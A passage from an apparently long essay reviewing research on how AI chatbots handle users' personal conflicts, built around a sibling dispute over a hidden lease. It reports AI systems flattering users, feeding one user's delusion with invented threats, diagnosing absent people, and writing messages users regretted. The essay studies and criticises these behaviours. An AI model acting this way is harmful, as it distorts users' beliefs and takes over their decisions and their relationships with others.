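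Dana's endorsement will not settle this conflict, because she might sincerely stand by the demeaning account today and a better one next year. The mediator can at least ask about things she can check, such as who noticed the bad clause in the first lease, and let her draw the conclusion. If the evidence does not change her mind, the mediator should not press further. Otherwise, a mediator could treat any disagreement as a sign of infiltration, much as the therapist treated his client's objection as a sign of guilt.

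Letting people refuse a description can make it less truthful when both parties have to accept it. If Dana and Ravi can each veto any word in a joint account, Ravi will strike out "hid", Dana will strike out "forgot", and they will be left with the vaguest description both can tolerate, which may well be "miscommunication". A rule meant to protect each person's account would then produce the account that serves Dana worst. It is safer to let each of them veto what the mediator says on their behalf, but not the other's account. They can agree on the date of the lease and the six weeks that followed, and keep separate explanations of why Ravi said nothing.

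The parties might also choose the inaccurate word deliberately. If both know what happened and decide to tell the staff there was a miscommunication, neither has had their own story replaced. They are being tactful, though the staff probably won't appreciate it if jobs depend on the second site.

The hardest case is a party who does not want the truth discussed. Dana might say, "I don't want to go through those six weeks again. I just want to move on." A mediator who insisted on a full account to protect her agency would be overriding her choice. The mediator can let her avoid the subject without describing it falsely, for example by saying, "You'd rather not go back over the six weeks when you didn't know about the lease." This respects her wish and keeps the facts available to her if she changes her mind.

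## What studies show when an AI responds to a user's conflict

Dana might type her complaint about Ravi into a chatbot instead of taking it to a mediator. Ravi would not be there to object, and the chatbot would have only her account of the café. It could agree with her, rewrite her account, ask questions that lead her towards a different one, or draft a message to her brother. If Ravi joined the conversation, it could also try to mediate between them.

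Researchers have studied all of these uses but have rarely measured agency, meaning people's control over how they understand a conflict and what they do about it. Mood, satisfaction and settlement are easier to measure, but they are poor substitutes for agency. Dana could leave a conversation calmer and rate it highly, yet come away with an account of her brother that she would not stand by a week later.

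### Affirming the user's account

AI systems built on language models are prone to sycophancy, affirming a user's views or conduct whether or not that is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common this is and tested how it affects people in a conflict.

Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the poster not to be at fault in 51% of these cases on average. In one example, retold by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that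 visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park. A forum can misjudge a dispute, and its verdicts probably reflect American norms, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is hard to explain a figure of 51% by borderline cases alone.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people each read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined being its author. They were then randomly assigned to read either GPT-4o's reply, which said the author was not in the wrong, or a rewritten reply, which said the author was. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The average of those last three answers, on a seven-point scale, measured willingness to repair the relationship. People who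 had read the affirming reply scored 28% lower on that measure than those who had read the other reply, and rated themselves 62% more in the right.

In the other, more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People in the affirming chats rated their willingness to repair 10% lower, or about half a point, and rated themselves 25% more in the right. The 10% figure is the better guide to what might happen to Dana, though it reflects what people intended just after the chat, not whether they apologised.

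Neither experiment included a neutral reply. Everyone in the comparison groups was told they were in the wrong, so criticism making people more willing to apologise may explain part of the gap. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. If Dana talked through the hidden lease and decided that she did not owe Ravi an apology, she would score low on repair even though she might well be right.

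In March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Science* under the same title. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, up from two with 1,604. Cheng and colleagues again conclude that a single sycophantic conversation makes people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They also report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, compared with 50% in the earlier version.

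To find out why affirmation might have this effect, Cheng and colleagues compared the wording of the AI's replies. The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to raise that person's point of view. A reply that praised Dana for standing up for herself, and never asked what Ravi had been afraid of, would fit the pattern. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such replies narrow users' attention to themselves. But the analysis was exploratory and did not measure what participants thought, so they may have considered the other person unprompted.

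Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 participants. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This weakens the proposed explanation and adds to the suspicion that the critical replies produced some of the original gap. It does not refute the earlier result, because the two studies measured different things.

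### Three weeks of agreement

The main experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, which ran from January to April 2026, included the missing neutral condition. The researchers set up an affirming version of GPT-4o, which supported the user's views, and a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to agree with users, the researchers added a step to remove any leftover praise from the neutral replies. Two of the experiments also included a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning.

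Ibrahim and colleagues began the longest experiment by randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to one of the three styles or to no AI. Over three weeks, those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers deliberately included decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, where thoughtless agreement could do harm.

People in the affirming group felt better understood by the AI than those in the neutral group, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group), but they spent just as much time with others. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but more certain than the people whose AI had challenged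 them. Here too, it seems to matter whether anyone questions the user's account, not only whether someone praises it.

In a shorter experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or neutral AI and then predicted how discussing it with someone close to them would go. After talking to the affirming AI, participants expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough. A chatbot that agreed Dana had been wronged could make the harder conversation with Ravi seem unnecessary to her. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because participants were thinking of a confidant, not an opponent.

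People like being affirmed. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one, and those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies 9% higher in quality than critical ones and described both kinds of AI as objective about equally often. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system has helped them think.

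Neither team measured agency directly. Feeling more in the right is a change of view, which may be for better or worse. To learn whether the new view was the person's own, the researchers would have had to tell participants how the AI had been set up and then ask whether they still agreed with that view. Cheng and colleagues revealed the set-up at the end of the live study, but only after collecting the ratings.

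Both teams used GPT-4o in their experiments, mostly a version from November 2024. Because they told the model how to behave, the effects on people should carry over to newer systems that reply in similar ways. The 51% figure is more likely to become outdated, since developers can make their models more or less agreeable.

### Rewriting the account

An AI can also give people a new version of their own story. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked people whether the new version still felt like theirs, so they came closer to measuring agency than the sycophancy researchers did.

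Twenty-eight people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o rewrote each text using *cognitive reframing*, a therapeutic technique for replacing a harsh interpretation with a more constructive one. The rewritten text stayed in the first person, so it read as if the participant had written it. Participants answered the same questions about both versions.

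| Rating | Scale | Average change | Participants who changed this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1 to 5 | −0.61 | 61% |
| Text is true to who I am now | 1 to 5 | −1.29 | 68% |
| Text is true to who I would like to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 54% |
| Text feels like my own | 1 to 5 | −1.93 | 79% |

Most people felt better after reading the rewritten text, even though it seemed less their own. If researchers had measured only mood, they would have judged the rewriting a success and missed that it made the text seem less personal.

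The interviews help explain the ratings. One participant had described her worry in detail, right up to the last moment, and complained that the AI had "smoothed over all the jagged parts". Another could not visit his family because of his visa. The AI had him say that he could find ways to stay connected, which he dismissed as "empty talk". Several people objected less to the advice than to having it presented as their own words. They would have accepted a suggestion more readily if it had addressed them as "you".

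Others found the AI's use of the first person helpful, including a man who said it was like hearing his own thoughts without being judged. One participant had both reactions. The AI's text described a past relationship in terms of whether it was "beneficial", a word she had not thought of, and this helped her reflect. But when the text went on to set out plans in her name, she responded, "Why are you trying to be me?"

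Ownership ratings fell partly because participants were comparing something they had just written with something a machine had written. The fall in authenticity is more informative, because people can recognise themselves in another person's words. Yang and colleagues did not include a human rewriter, so it is unclear how much of the discomfort was due to AI. They also collected the ratings before participants could edit the new text, and editing might have restored some of the lost ownership. Participants wrote about many kinds of stress, including visas and internships as well as other people. Yang and colleagues ran the sessions in the summer of 2024, with an early model.

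Kommers, Hemment and colleagues (2026), in *The House with a Million Windows*, tried a design in which the user writes the final version of the story. In a text-based game, the player tells a character called the Gatekeeper a true story that still troubles them, then looks through the windows of a house. Each window shows the story as retold by Llama 3.3 in the style of a well-known literary work. Dana could read about the lease as Jane Austen might have told it, with irony about everyone involved and a plot driven by hasty judgements. The player can ask for changes and look up the rules behind each retelling. At the end, the Gatekeeper asks the player to tell the story again in their own words.

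Forty people played the game once. Their scores on a narrative identity questionnaire, which measures how strongly people rely on stories for their sense of self, rose from 4.55 to 4.75. The study had no control group, so Kommers and colleagues cannot rule out that an hour of writing about oneself would have had the same effect. Strawson would also deny that relying more on stories is an improvement.

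The evidence on ownership comes from ten experts whom the researchers recruited through their own network. One said the final version still felt "very my own", and another said the famous styles gave them something to react against in their writing. People may plausibly feel more ownership of a story if they see several alternatives and write the last version themselves, but there are too few comments to establish this, and experts recruited this way are likely to be favorable.

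### Guiding a re-authoring

*Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to narrative mediation, a chatbot that imitates a narrative therapist and leaves the client to supply the new story. It works through four stages: building trust, externalizing the problem, re-authoring, and reconnecting the client with important relationships. Before each reply, GPT-4o judges which stage the client has reached and how deeply the next question should probe. The system then retrieves similar replies by expert therapists to use as examples for its own.

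Feng and colleagues first tested their system on 260 clients simulated by GPT-4o. They then had 200 people, mostly students, talk about a personal difficulty for at least half an hour with one of ten systems, without knowing which. Another 30 people compared versions of the narrative system. The 20 participants who talked with the full narrative system rated it 3.42 out of 5 for uncovering alternative stories, while those who used ordinary GPT-4o rated it 2.52. The two systems scored almost the same for reassurance. This suggests that the narrative structure added something beyond a sympathetic manner, at least in the users' opinion.

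Feng and colleagues also looked for change in what clients said. Psychotherapy researchers call passages *innovative moments* when a client departs from the problem story, for example by reporting a new way of acting or describing how they have changed. Two trained coders marked these passages in ten sessions per system. The passages made up 29.7% of the conversation with the narrative system and 21.9% with ordinary GPT-4o.

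This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the score depends partly on how much the chatbot says. Feng and colleagues divide the client's marked words by all the words in the conversation, including the chatbot's, so a chatbot that says less will score higher even if the client says exactly the same things. In the follow-up test, the narrative system's replies averaged 66 words and those of ordinary GPT-4o averaged 113. If a client said 40 words per turn and the coders marked all of them, the difference in reply length alone would produce scores of 38% (40 of 106 words) for the narrative system and 26% (40 of 153) for GPT-4o, a larger gap than the one in the study.

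Comparing the shares of early and later moments avoids this problem. In early moments, clients gain some distance from their problem, while later moments concern the change itself. In the study, later moments made up about 65% of the marked speech with the narrative system and about 50% with ordinary GPT-4o, so the narrative system does seem to have drawn out more talk of change.

An innovative moment is counted when a client says something new, whether the client has adopted the new story or is politely going along with it. With simulated clients, some ordinary models produced more innovative moments than the narrative system did, and Feng and colleagues suspect that these clients were too compliant. The recorded therapy sessions showed that human clients can be compliant too.

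The measure also reflects only the client's side of the conflict. One of the study's examples of progress is a client who says that parents should love their children and "not constantly judge them", but the parents might describe the situation differently. If Dana said that no decent brother would sign a lease alone, a coder could count this as a protest against the problem, while a mediator might see it as a repeat of the conflict story. Feng and colleagues did not follow up with their participants, and they accept that longer studies are needed to show whether these changes in speech improve well-being.

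### Speaking for the user

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) was an early experiment in rewriting what people say to each other. This online platform for small disputes used GPT-4 to suggest a milder message when a party typed an angry one. The party could send the suggestion, edit it first or send the original.

The milder messages sometimes changed the meaning as well as the tone. In one example, a person who had lent a friend $1,000 wrote, "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" The suggested version began its appeal for repayment with "As friends", which took back the sender's decision to end the friendship. In another, the sender had told a neighbour about an overhanging tree on 3 April, but the suggested version said only that the sender had "noticed" it that day. Leaving out the warning could matter in a dispute over who should have acted.

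Westermann and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to keep the content of each message but also to make it more encouraging of a settlement. These aims can conflict, and the researchers were right to let users send the original. They published only a first qualitative evaluation, so their examples show what such a system may do to a message but not how often people would notice the change.

People now ask chatbots to write entire messages for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

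Their measure is the closest to agency of any in these studies. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgements are not truly their own, or actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower the person.

In some conversations the AI wrote all of the user's romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users came back after each reply to ask what to say next. In others it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's description. When the AI risked distorting a user's beliefs, the subject was most often another person's state of mind. If an AI confidently diagnosed Ravi, Dana would find it harder to stop seeing him as a liar.

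Some users regretted sending the AI's messages to partners, relatives or former partners. The summary of about 50 such cases includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrations rather than exact quotes. Many of the messages had made the conflict worse or led the other person to block the user.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their own values appeared in 0.018%, which would be about 270 conversations in the sample. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

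These figures could be wrong in either direction. Few people who regret a message will go back and tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues regard their count of actual harm as a likely minimum. But people also regret messages that were entirely their own and were badly received, so "It wasn't me" is better evidence of lost agency than "I regretted it instantly". The 8% figure also depends on where the classifier draws the line between mild and moderate. When Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because an error of one level can put a rating on the wrong side of that line.

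Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is consistent with the experiments, where people preferred affirming replies, and companies that train their models on such ratings have reason to be cautious.

### Mediating between two people

When both parties are present, an AI at least gets a second account of the conflict. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared AI mediators with novice human mediators and with no mediator. In their role-play, a buyer has received what he believes is the wrong basketball jersey for a sick nephew, the seller has refused a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The 164 people who played the seller typed messages to a buyer who was always GPT-4o, which they learned only afterwards.

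A small version of GPT-5 decided when to intervene, and the full model wrote the messages. The human mediators were 50 online workers with a short page of instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with a trained mediator.

Disputes ended without agreement in 47% of cases with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. On a scale from zero to one, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from an average of 0.24 before the AI intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators made no significant difference. But another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotion from the text, and its scores agreed moderately with human judgements of anger and not at all with human judgements of fear. The result is best read as a change in how angrily the sellers wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

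There was also weaker evidence that the AI helped the two sides find better deals when they cared about different things. It proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it suggested a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both reviews updated either way. A typical human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise. The AI was practising a directive form of problem-solving mediation. Both the AI and the human mediators could see each side's private list of priorities.

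When sellers ranked those priorities again after the dispute, the new ranking matched the old one only moderately. Some may have answered carelessly the first time, and some may have changed their minds while they argued. Hale and Gratch scored each deal by the original priorities, so the score would not reflect a seller's coming to care more about an apology than about the money. They state that an AI mediator must not impose a solution or undermine the parties' self-determination, but points and the tone of messages cannot show whether their mediator did so.

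## Whether an AI's reframing supports the user's agency or replaces it

When Dana complains to a chatbot instead of a mediator, her brother Ravi cannot answer, which changes what reflection and re-authoring can do.

When a transformative mediator repeats Dana's accusation back to her ("You're saying he's a liar"), Ravi hears it too, and everyone knows he will get a turn. His presence makes it clear that Dana's account is one of two. In a chat, hers is the only account, so she may take the repetition as agreement, especially if it comes with a sympathetic phrase. This is conjecture, since the experiments on sycophancy compared affirming replies with critical or neutral ones and did not test a bare reflection.

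Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, written between 1964 and 1966, imitated a therapist by repeating a user's keywords or asking stock questions. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, argue that today's chatbots do more than repeat. They compare chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever a partner offers and build on it ("yes, and"). But actors also develop a scene through resistance and tension, whereas a chatbot tends to validate the user at every stage, which Roine and colleagues call "yes, and yes". They studied a few notorious conversations, some of which ended in delusion or suicide, so their work shows how far affirmation can go but not what usually happens in everyday conversations, such as a complaint about a brother.

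An alternative story needs Ravi's own account. If a mediator asks about the flood, he can describe what he did, and Dana can dispute it. If an AI suggests that he hid the lease out of fear, she and the AI can only guess whether that is right. Sharma and colleagues found that when conversations with Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude was most often validating what the user already thought. The next most common problem was false precision, meaning specific answers to questions that nobody could answer from the conversation, and saying that Ravi was afraid would be an example even if it were true.

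### Coaching one party

Narrative mediators already have a method for working with one person. Winslade and Pangborn call it narrative conflict coaching, and suggest it when the other party refuses mediation or before a joint meeting. The coach helps the client decide how to act while the conflict continues. Winslade and Pangborn do not expect coaching to resolve the conflict, because that would take both people.

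Their guide has 16 steps in three parts. The coach first tries to understand the conflict story by asking what happened and in what order, what the people involved wanted, which shared ideas shaped the situation, and what seems to be driving it. Next, the coach uses double listening, externalizing and mapping effects, as in narrative mediation. Finally, the coach and client build a counter story from times that were closer to what the client wants, trace the history of the values behind it, and consider how the client would act on those values in future.

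Only two of the sample questions are directly about the absent person's mind. They concern what that person intended and was assuming, and the client can only guess at the answers. The questions that develop the counter story are all about the client. This division is sensible because Dana can vouch for her own conduct but not for what Ravi felt. If she remembers spotting a bad clause in the first lease, she can build on that without his help.

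The coaching conversation with Jocelyn, the supervisor in conflict with her acting boss, shows both kinds of story. When he told her to drive the county's car, she asked whether everyone would have to, and he backed down. Winslade used this exchange to develop an account of her as someone who knows how to stand up for herself. She had been there, so she could judge whether the account was fair.

Later, Jocelyn said she felt sorry for her boss, whom she called "his own worst enemy". Winslade asked, "You almost feel compassion for him?" and she answered "Yeah". Pity of this kind can be close to contempt, so "compassion" was a generous word for it. But Jocelyn then gave her own reason, that people had stood by her when she was not nice. This is much better evidence that she had adopted the word than her first "Yeah".

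The staff's complaints of bullying do not come up again in the published extracts as the compassionate counter story develops. Jocelyn's boss had no chance to dispute her description of him as almost paranoid. Jocelyn was a volunteer who had recently finished a master's degree in counselling, so she may have known what sort of ending the coach was hoping for.

Winslade and Pangborn anticipate the worry that working on oneself means neglecting the other person. They draw on Michel Foucault's idea of the "care of the self", the deliberate shaping of one's own life, and argue that it prepares a person to respond well to others. Their argument assumes that the client will eventually deal with the other person, but talking to an AI may make that seem unnecessary. A chatbot can also produce a finished story from a single message, whereas the coach mostly asks questions.

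### Four replies to Dana

Suppose Dana tells an AI about the lease and the six weeks of silence, and adds, "He's a liar and he has always walked all over me." She does not mention the flood. The AI could reply in any of these invented ways:

- *Reflection:* "You're saying that Ravi hid the lease for six weeks, that he's a liar, and that he has always walked all over you."
- *Externalizing question:* "What has the hidden lease been doing to you, and to how you and Ravi run the café?"
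- *Marked guesses:* "I've only heard your side, so these are guesses. He may have wanted to get his way without an argument. He may have been afraid you'd say no. He may have meant to tell you and found it harder each week. Whichever it was, he kept it from you. Do you know anything that fits one of these, or rules it out?"
- *Finished retelling:* "Ravi saw a chance to build something for you both and panicked at the thought of disappointing you. He isn't a liar. He lost his nerve, and the two of you had a breakdown in communication that an honest talk can mend."

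The table applies the four tests for whether an account is still a person's own. The entries are judgements about the wording, not experimental results.

| Reply | Source | Refusal | Endorsement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Dana's words throughout | Easy, but she may see nothing to refuse | Likely today, less certain when she is calm | Accurate about what she said; leaves "always" unexamined |
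| Externalizing question | Her event, with the AI's assumption that the lease is the problem | She can reject the assumption if she notices it | No new account to endorse yet | Keeps the concealment but omits who did it |
| Marked guesses | The AI's ideas, for her to check against her knowledge | Invited openly | Depends on what she finds out | Separates the known fact from the guesses |
| Finished retelling | The AI's, apart from the lease | She must reject a kind and complete account | Doubtful once she learns that the AI had no evidence | States unknown motives as facts and calls concealment a breakdown in communication |

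The reflection passes the test of source because it adds nothing, but for the same reason it may only make Dana surer of the view she started with. The AI could ask "Always?" and let her answer. Bush and Pope would probably object even to that, because the question singles out the word the AI doubts. The case for asking is stronger here than in mediation, because her brother isn't present to dispute it.

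The externalizing question works less well in a chat because Dana has to speak for Ravi too, so it would be better to ask only what the hidden lease has been doing to her. Even then, an AI that helps her reflect could make her too confident that she understands her brother. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, describes a similar effect in a study of chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health. The chatbots made people feel more capable, but also led them to overestimate how well they could diagnose themselves and to delay seeking medical help.

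The marked guesses do best overall, but a list of three may look complete. Ravi might have had another reason, such as a debt he was hiding. Dana might also remember an explanation a week later but forget that it was a guess. This risk is conjecture, but an AI could reduce it by repeating the label each time it mentions the explanation. The AI should also respond to her anger before listing guesses, because someone who has just been deceived may not want to discuss her brother's motives.

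The finished retelling is partly right, since Ravi did fear that Dana would refuse. But the AI did not know this, and Dana would have no good reason to believe it. The retelling's form may matter too. In a study that *AI-Mediated Self* cites, people experienced letters from a future self as representing them, but often saw chat agents as friends or counsellors. So the same retelling might come closer to replacing Dana's account if the AI wrote it in her voice.

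Dana can probably refuse an AI's suggestion more easily than a mediator's, because nobody is watching and she can close the window. But a sycophantic system gives in too easily. If she answers the guesses with "No, he's just a liar" and the AI agrees that she knows him best, her refusal has changed what the AI does next, as the test requires. However, the AI has also dropped a reasonable possibility and endorsed a judgement it cannot support. A better answer would be, "I can't tell whether he's a liar. You've told me that he hid this from you for six weeks, and that matters whatever his reasons were." Dana could then reject the guesses without the AI siding with her against him.

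### The case for reshaping

Mirroring can be harmful when someone's own story is hurting them. If Dana believes she is no good at business, an AI that reflects this belief every evening may help sustain it. Mirroring is also a choice, as it is for mediators, and companies have a commercial reason to choose it because users tend to rate affirming replies highly. A developer that simply trained its model on what users liked would therefore still be influencing their stories.

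*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives a further reason for an AI to offer some resistance. People work out who they are partly by talking to others, who confirm some of what they say and question the rest. Osler's sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but would question a claim that she is a quiet one. A chatbot has no such independent knowledge of the user. On Osler's view, users have too much control over the conversation, because they can choose what to disclose and keep prompting until the chatbot agrees. They may then mistake its agreement for another person's confirmation.

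The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, shows how badly an AI's reframing can go. Over three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematical framework. Roine and colleagues describe how ChatGPT answered each of his doubts with a new storyline. When he mentioned his lack of education, it compared him to Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When he wanted proof, it told him the work could break standard encryption and he had to warn people. When the authorities did not reply, it told him a security agency was probably watching him. He escaped the delusion by consulting another chatbot, Gemini, which told him he had seen how convincingly a language model can produce a false narrative.

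Gemini did more for Brooks's agency by contradicting him outright than it could have done with sympathy. But ChatGPT had also been reshaping his story, with him as its hero, so the case supports challenging a user's account more than it supports supplying a new one. The case is also extreme, and Roine and colleagues point out that Brooks, who now campaigns for responsible use of these systems, probably released only selected parts of the conversation.

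There is much less evidence that reshaping helps with ordinary conflicts. People were less certain after talking with a challenging AI than with an affirming one, but someone can become less certain of a correct view. Dana might treat her brother more fairly, or make a better decision about the café, after an AI helped her revise her story, but this remains conjecture.

### The case against reshaping

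Critics worry first that people will adopt an AI's account because it is well written. *AI-Mediated Self* describes research by Fitzsimons and colleagues on American teenagers who used language models to write college application essays. These essays were less personally meaningful and less representative of the students than the ones they wrote alone, yet the students considered them "higher-quality" and became less confident in their own abilities. Dana might similarly abandon her angry sentence, even where it was right, because it looked crude beside a balanced paragraph about fear and trust.

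Most participants in the study by Yang and colleagues, however, felt that the rewritten text was less their own. The results may differ because college applicants write for readers who reward polish, whereas those participants were writing about private stress. If so, Dana is more likely to adopt an AI's words in a message to Ravi than in her own reflections. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that some users accepted drafted messages with just "perfect" or "I'll send this".

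A related danger is what the philosopher Eleanor Byrne calls *narrative deference*, in which one person gives another authority over an experience that is central to their own life story. Someone with memory loss may reasonably defer to a relative who was there. Osler thinks people may also defer to a chatbot, which did not witness the events, because it seems as understanding as a person and as impartial as a machine. She considers this impartiality an illusion, since models learn from text full of social prejudice. Dana might get a story in which the brother naturally takes the risks and the sister learns to be supportive. Osler's argument is philosophical, and she does not measure how often people defer this way.

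Sharma and colleagues object to an AI's judgements about values as well as facts. They hold that an AI that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned" it is. In some of the conversations they studied, the AI divided the blame for a dispute into percentages. An AI that has heard only Dana's side has no basis for telling her that 70 per cent of the fault was Ravi's, but the number can make the judgement look calculated.

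They found no clear case in which a user had taken on a value judgement that was not their own. This is weak reassurance, because users may never notice such a change. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs that the AI had validated still held those beliefs. Endorsement is therefore an imperfect test, since a person may stand by an account because the AI was persuasive. Dana would need to learn how the account arose, and ideally hear from Ravi, before her endorsement meant much.

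The remaining worry is scale, because a mediator who favours one plot can influence only their own clients, while a single model may offer the same plot to millions of people. Fitzsimons and colleagues found that applicants took on generic story templates from the AI, and Roine and colleagues found that chatbots reused familiar plots, such as the lone hero with a loyal helper. Neither finding shows that people who bring different family quarrels to the same model leave with similar stories, so this part of the argument is conjecture. Friends and relatives also use stock plots. But if Ravi used the same chatbot, it might tell him that he was brave to back his own judgement and tell Dana that she was right to feel betrayed. Each would then return with a better-written version of the quarrel. Alternatively, it might tell both that they had a breakdown in communication, and they might accept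 that explanation even though it was false.

The argument for reshaping is most convincing when the story is about Dana herself, because she can check it against evidence about her own abilities and wishes, and least convincing when the story is about Ravi's motives. An AI therefore has good reason to ask whether she has ever judged a lease well, and much less reason to tell her why he hid one. The two subjects can overlap, since "You deserve better" is partly a judgement of Ravi. But when she wants to understand his reasons, the most useful question may be "What would you want to ask him?", because it directs her to the one person who knows them.

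The same caution applies when Dana wants help with a message. *AI-Mediated Self* distinguishes improving a text from helping someone decide what it should express, and recommends that designers keep the user's authorship distinct from the system's. An AI could ask Dana what she wants Ravi to understand before it drafts anything. It could then show her which parts of the draft she had not written or asked for.

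### What OpenAI's guidelines require

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to understand human values as well as follow instructions. In the Spec, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who on an ordinary reading would include Ravi.

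An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible, and ruled out using the models for manipulation. When OpenAI presented another earlier version, it said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

These principles give some support to both kinds of mediation. Avoiding an agenda is very close to Bush and Pope's ideal, and would favour reflecting Dana's words back to her. An AI trying to strengthen her ability to understand the conflict could be justified in asking about assumptions she has not noticed, as a narrative mediator would. Retelling her story without being asked seems to conflict with both principles. But Dana might ask the AI to help her see Ravi more kindly. Newsroom America quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation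 of this approach", so the AI could then write a kinder account, provided it did not present its guesses about him as facts.

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant not to say yes to everything and allowed it to push back politely when a request went against the user's interests. Two months later, an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. According to Roine and colleagues, the company attributed the problem partly to its use of user feedback in training. A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour it describes, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

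In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the latest version of the spec similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Dana's case is difficult. Almost everyone would agree that an AI should not manipulate her, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it steers her by suggesting that Ravi was afraid.

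### When a user describes abuse

Suppose another user writes, "He pushed me against the wall last night. He goes through my phone. He only gets like this because I wind him up." All four kinds of reply could do harm here.

A faithful reflection would repeat her claim that she causes the violence. An externalizing question about what "the tension" is doing to them both would leave out the man who pushed her, which is the concealment Todd and Wade criticise. If the AI speculated that he might be afraid of losing her, it could encourage her to be patient with him. A finished retelling about two people under strain would sound wise while combining all of these faults.

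The usual signs of respect for a user's autonomy can be misleading in such a case. Sharma and colleagues' scale for value judgements gives a conversation the safest rating if the AI helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. That standard suits the quarrel over the lease, but applying it to the push could make the man's responsibility look like an open question. Leaving a user's misperceptions unchallenged does count against an AI on their separate scale for distorted beliefs, which might cover her belief that she is to blame.

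Osler gives a hypothetical example of how a gentle story can harm someone even when nobody intends to deceive them. A phone automatically arranges a couple's photographs into a video with sentimental music, leaving out the bad days. A person who lived through an abusive relationship might then lose confidence in her own memory of it. Osler connects this with *narrative gaslighting*, the philosopher Regina Fabry's term for undermining people's confidence that they can tell their own story reliably. An AI that retold the incident at the wall more kindly would contradict the user's memory far more directly than the video does.

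An AI can also make the opposite mistake. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI called partners "abusive" and told users "you must leave", again after hearing only one side. Even when the label is accurate, an AI that orders the user to leave takes over a decision that belongs to the user, and leaving a violent partner can be dangerous.

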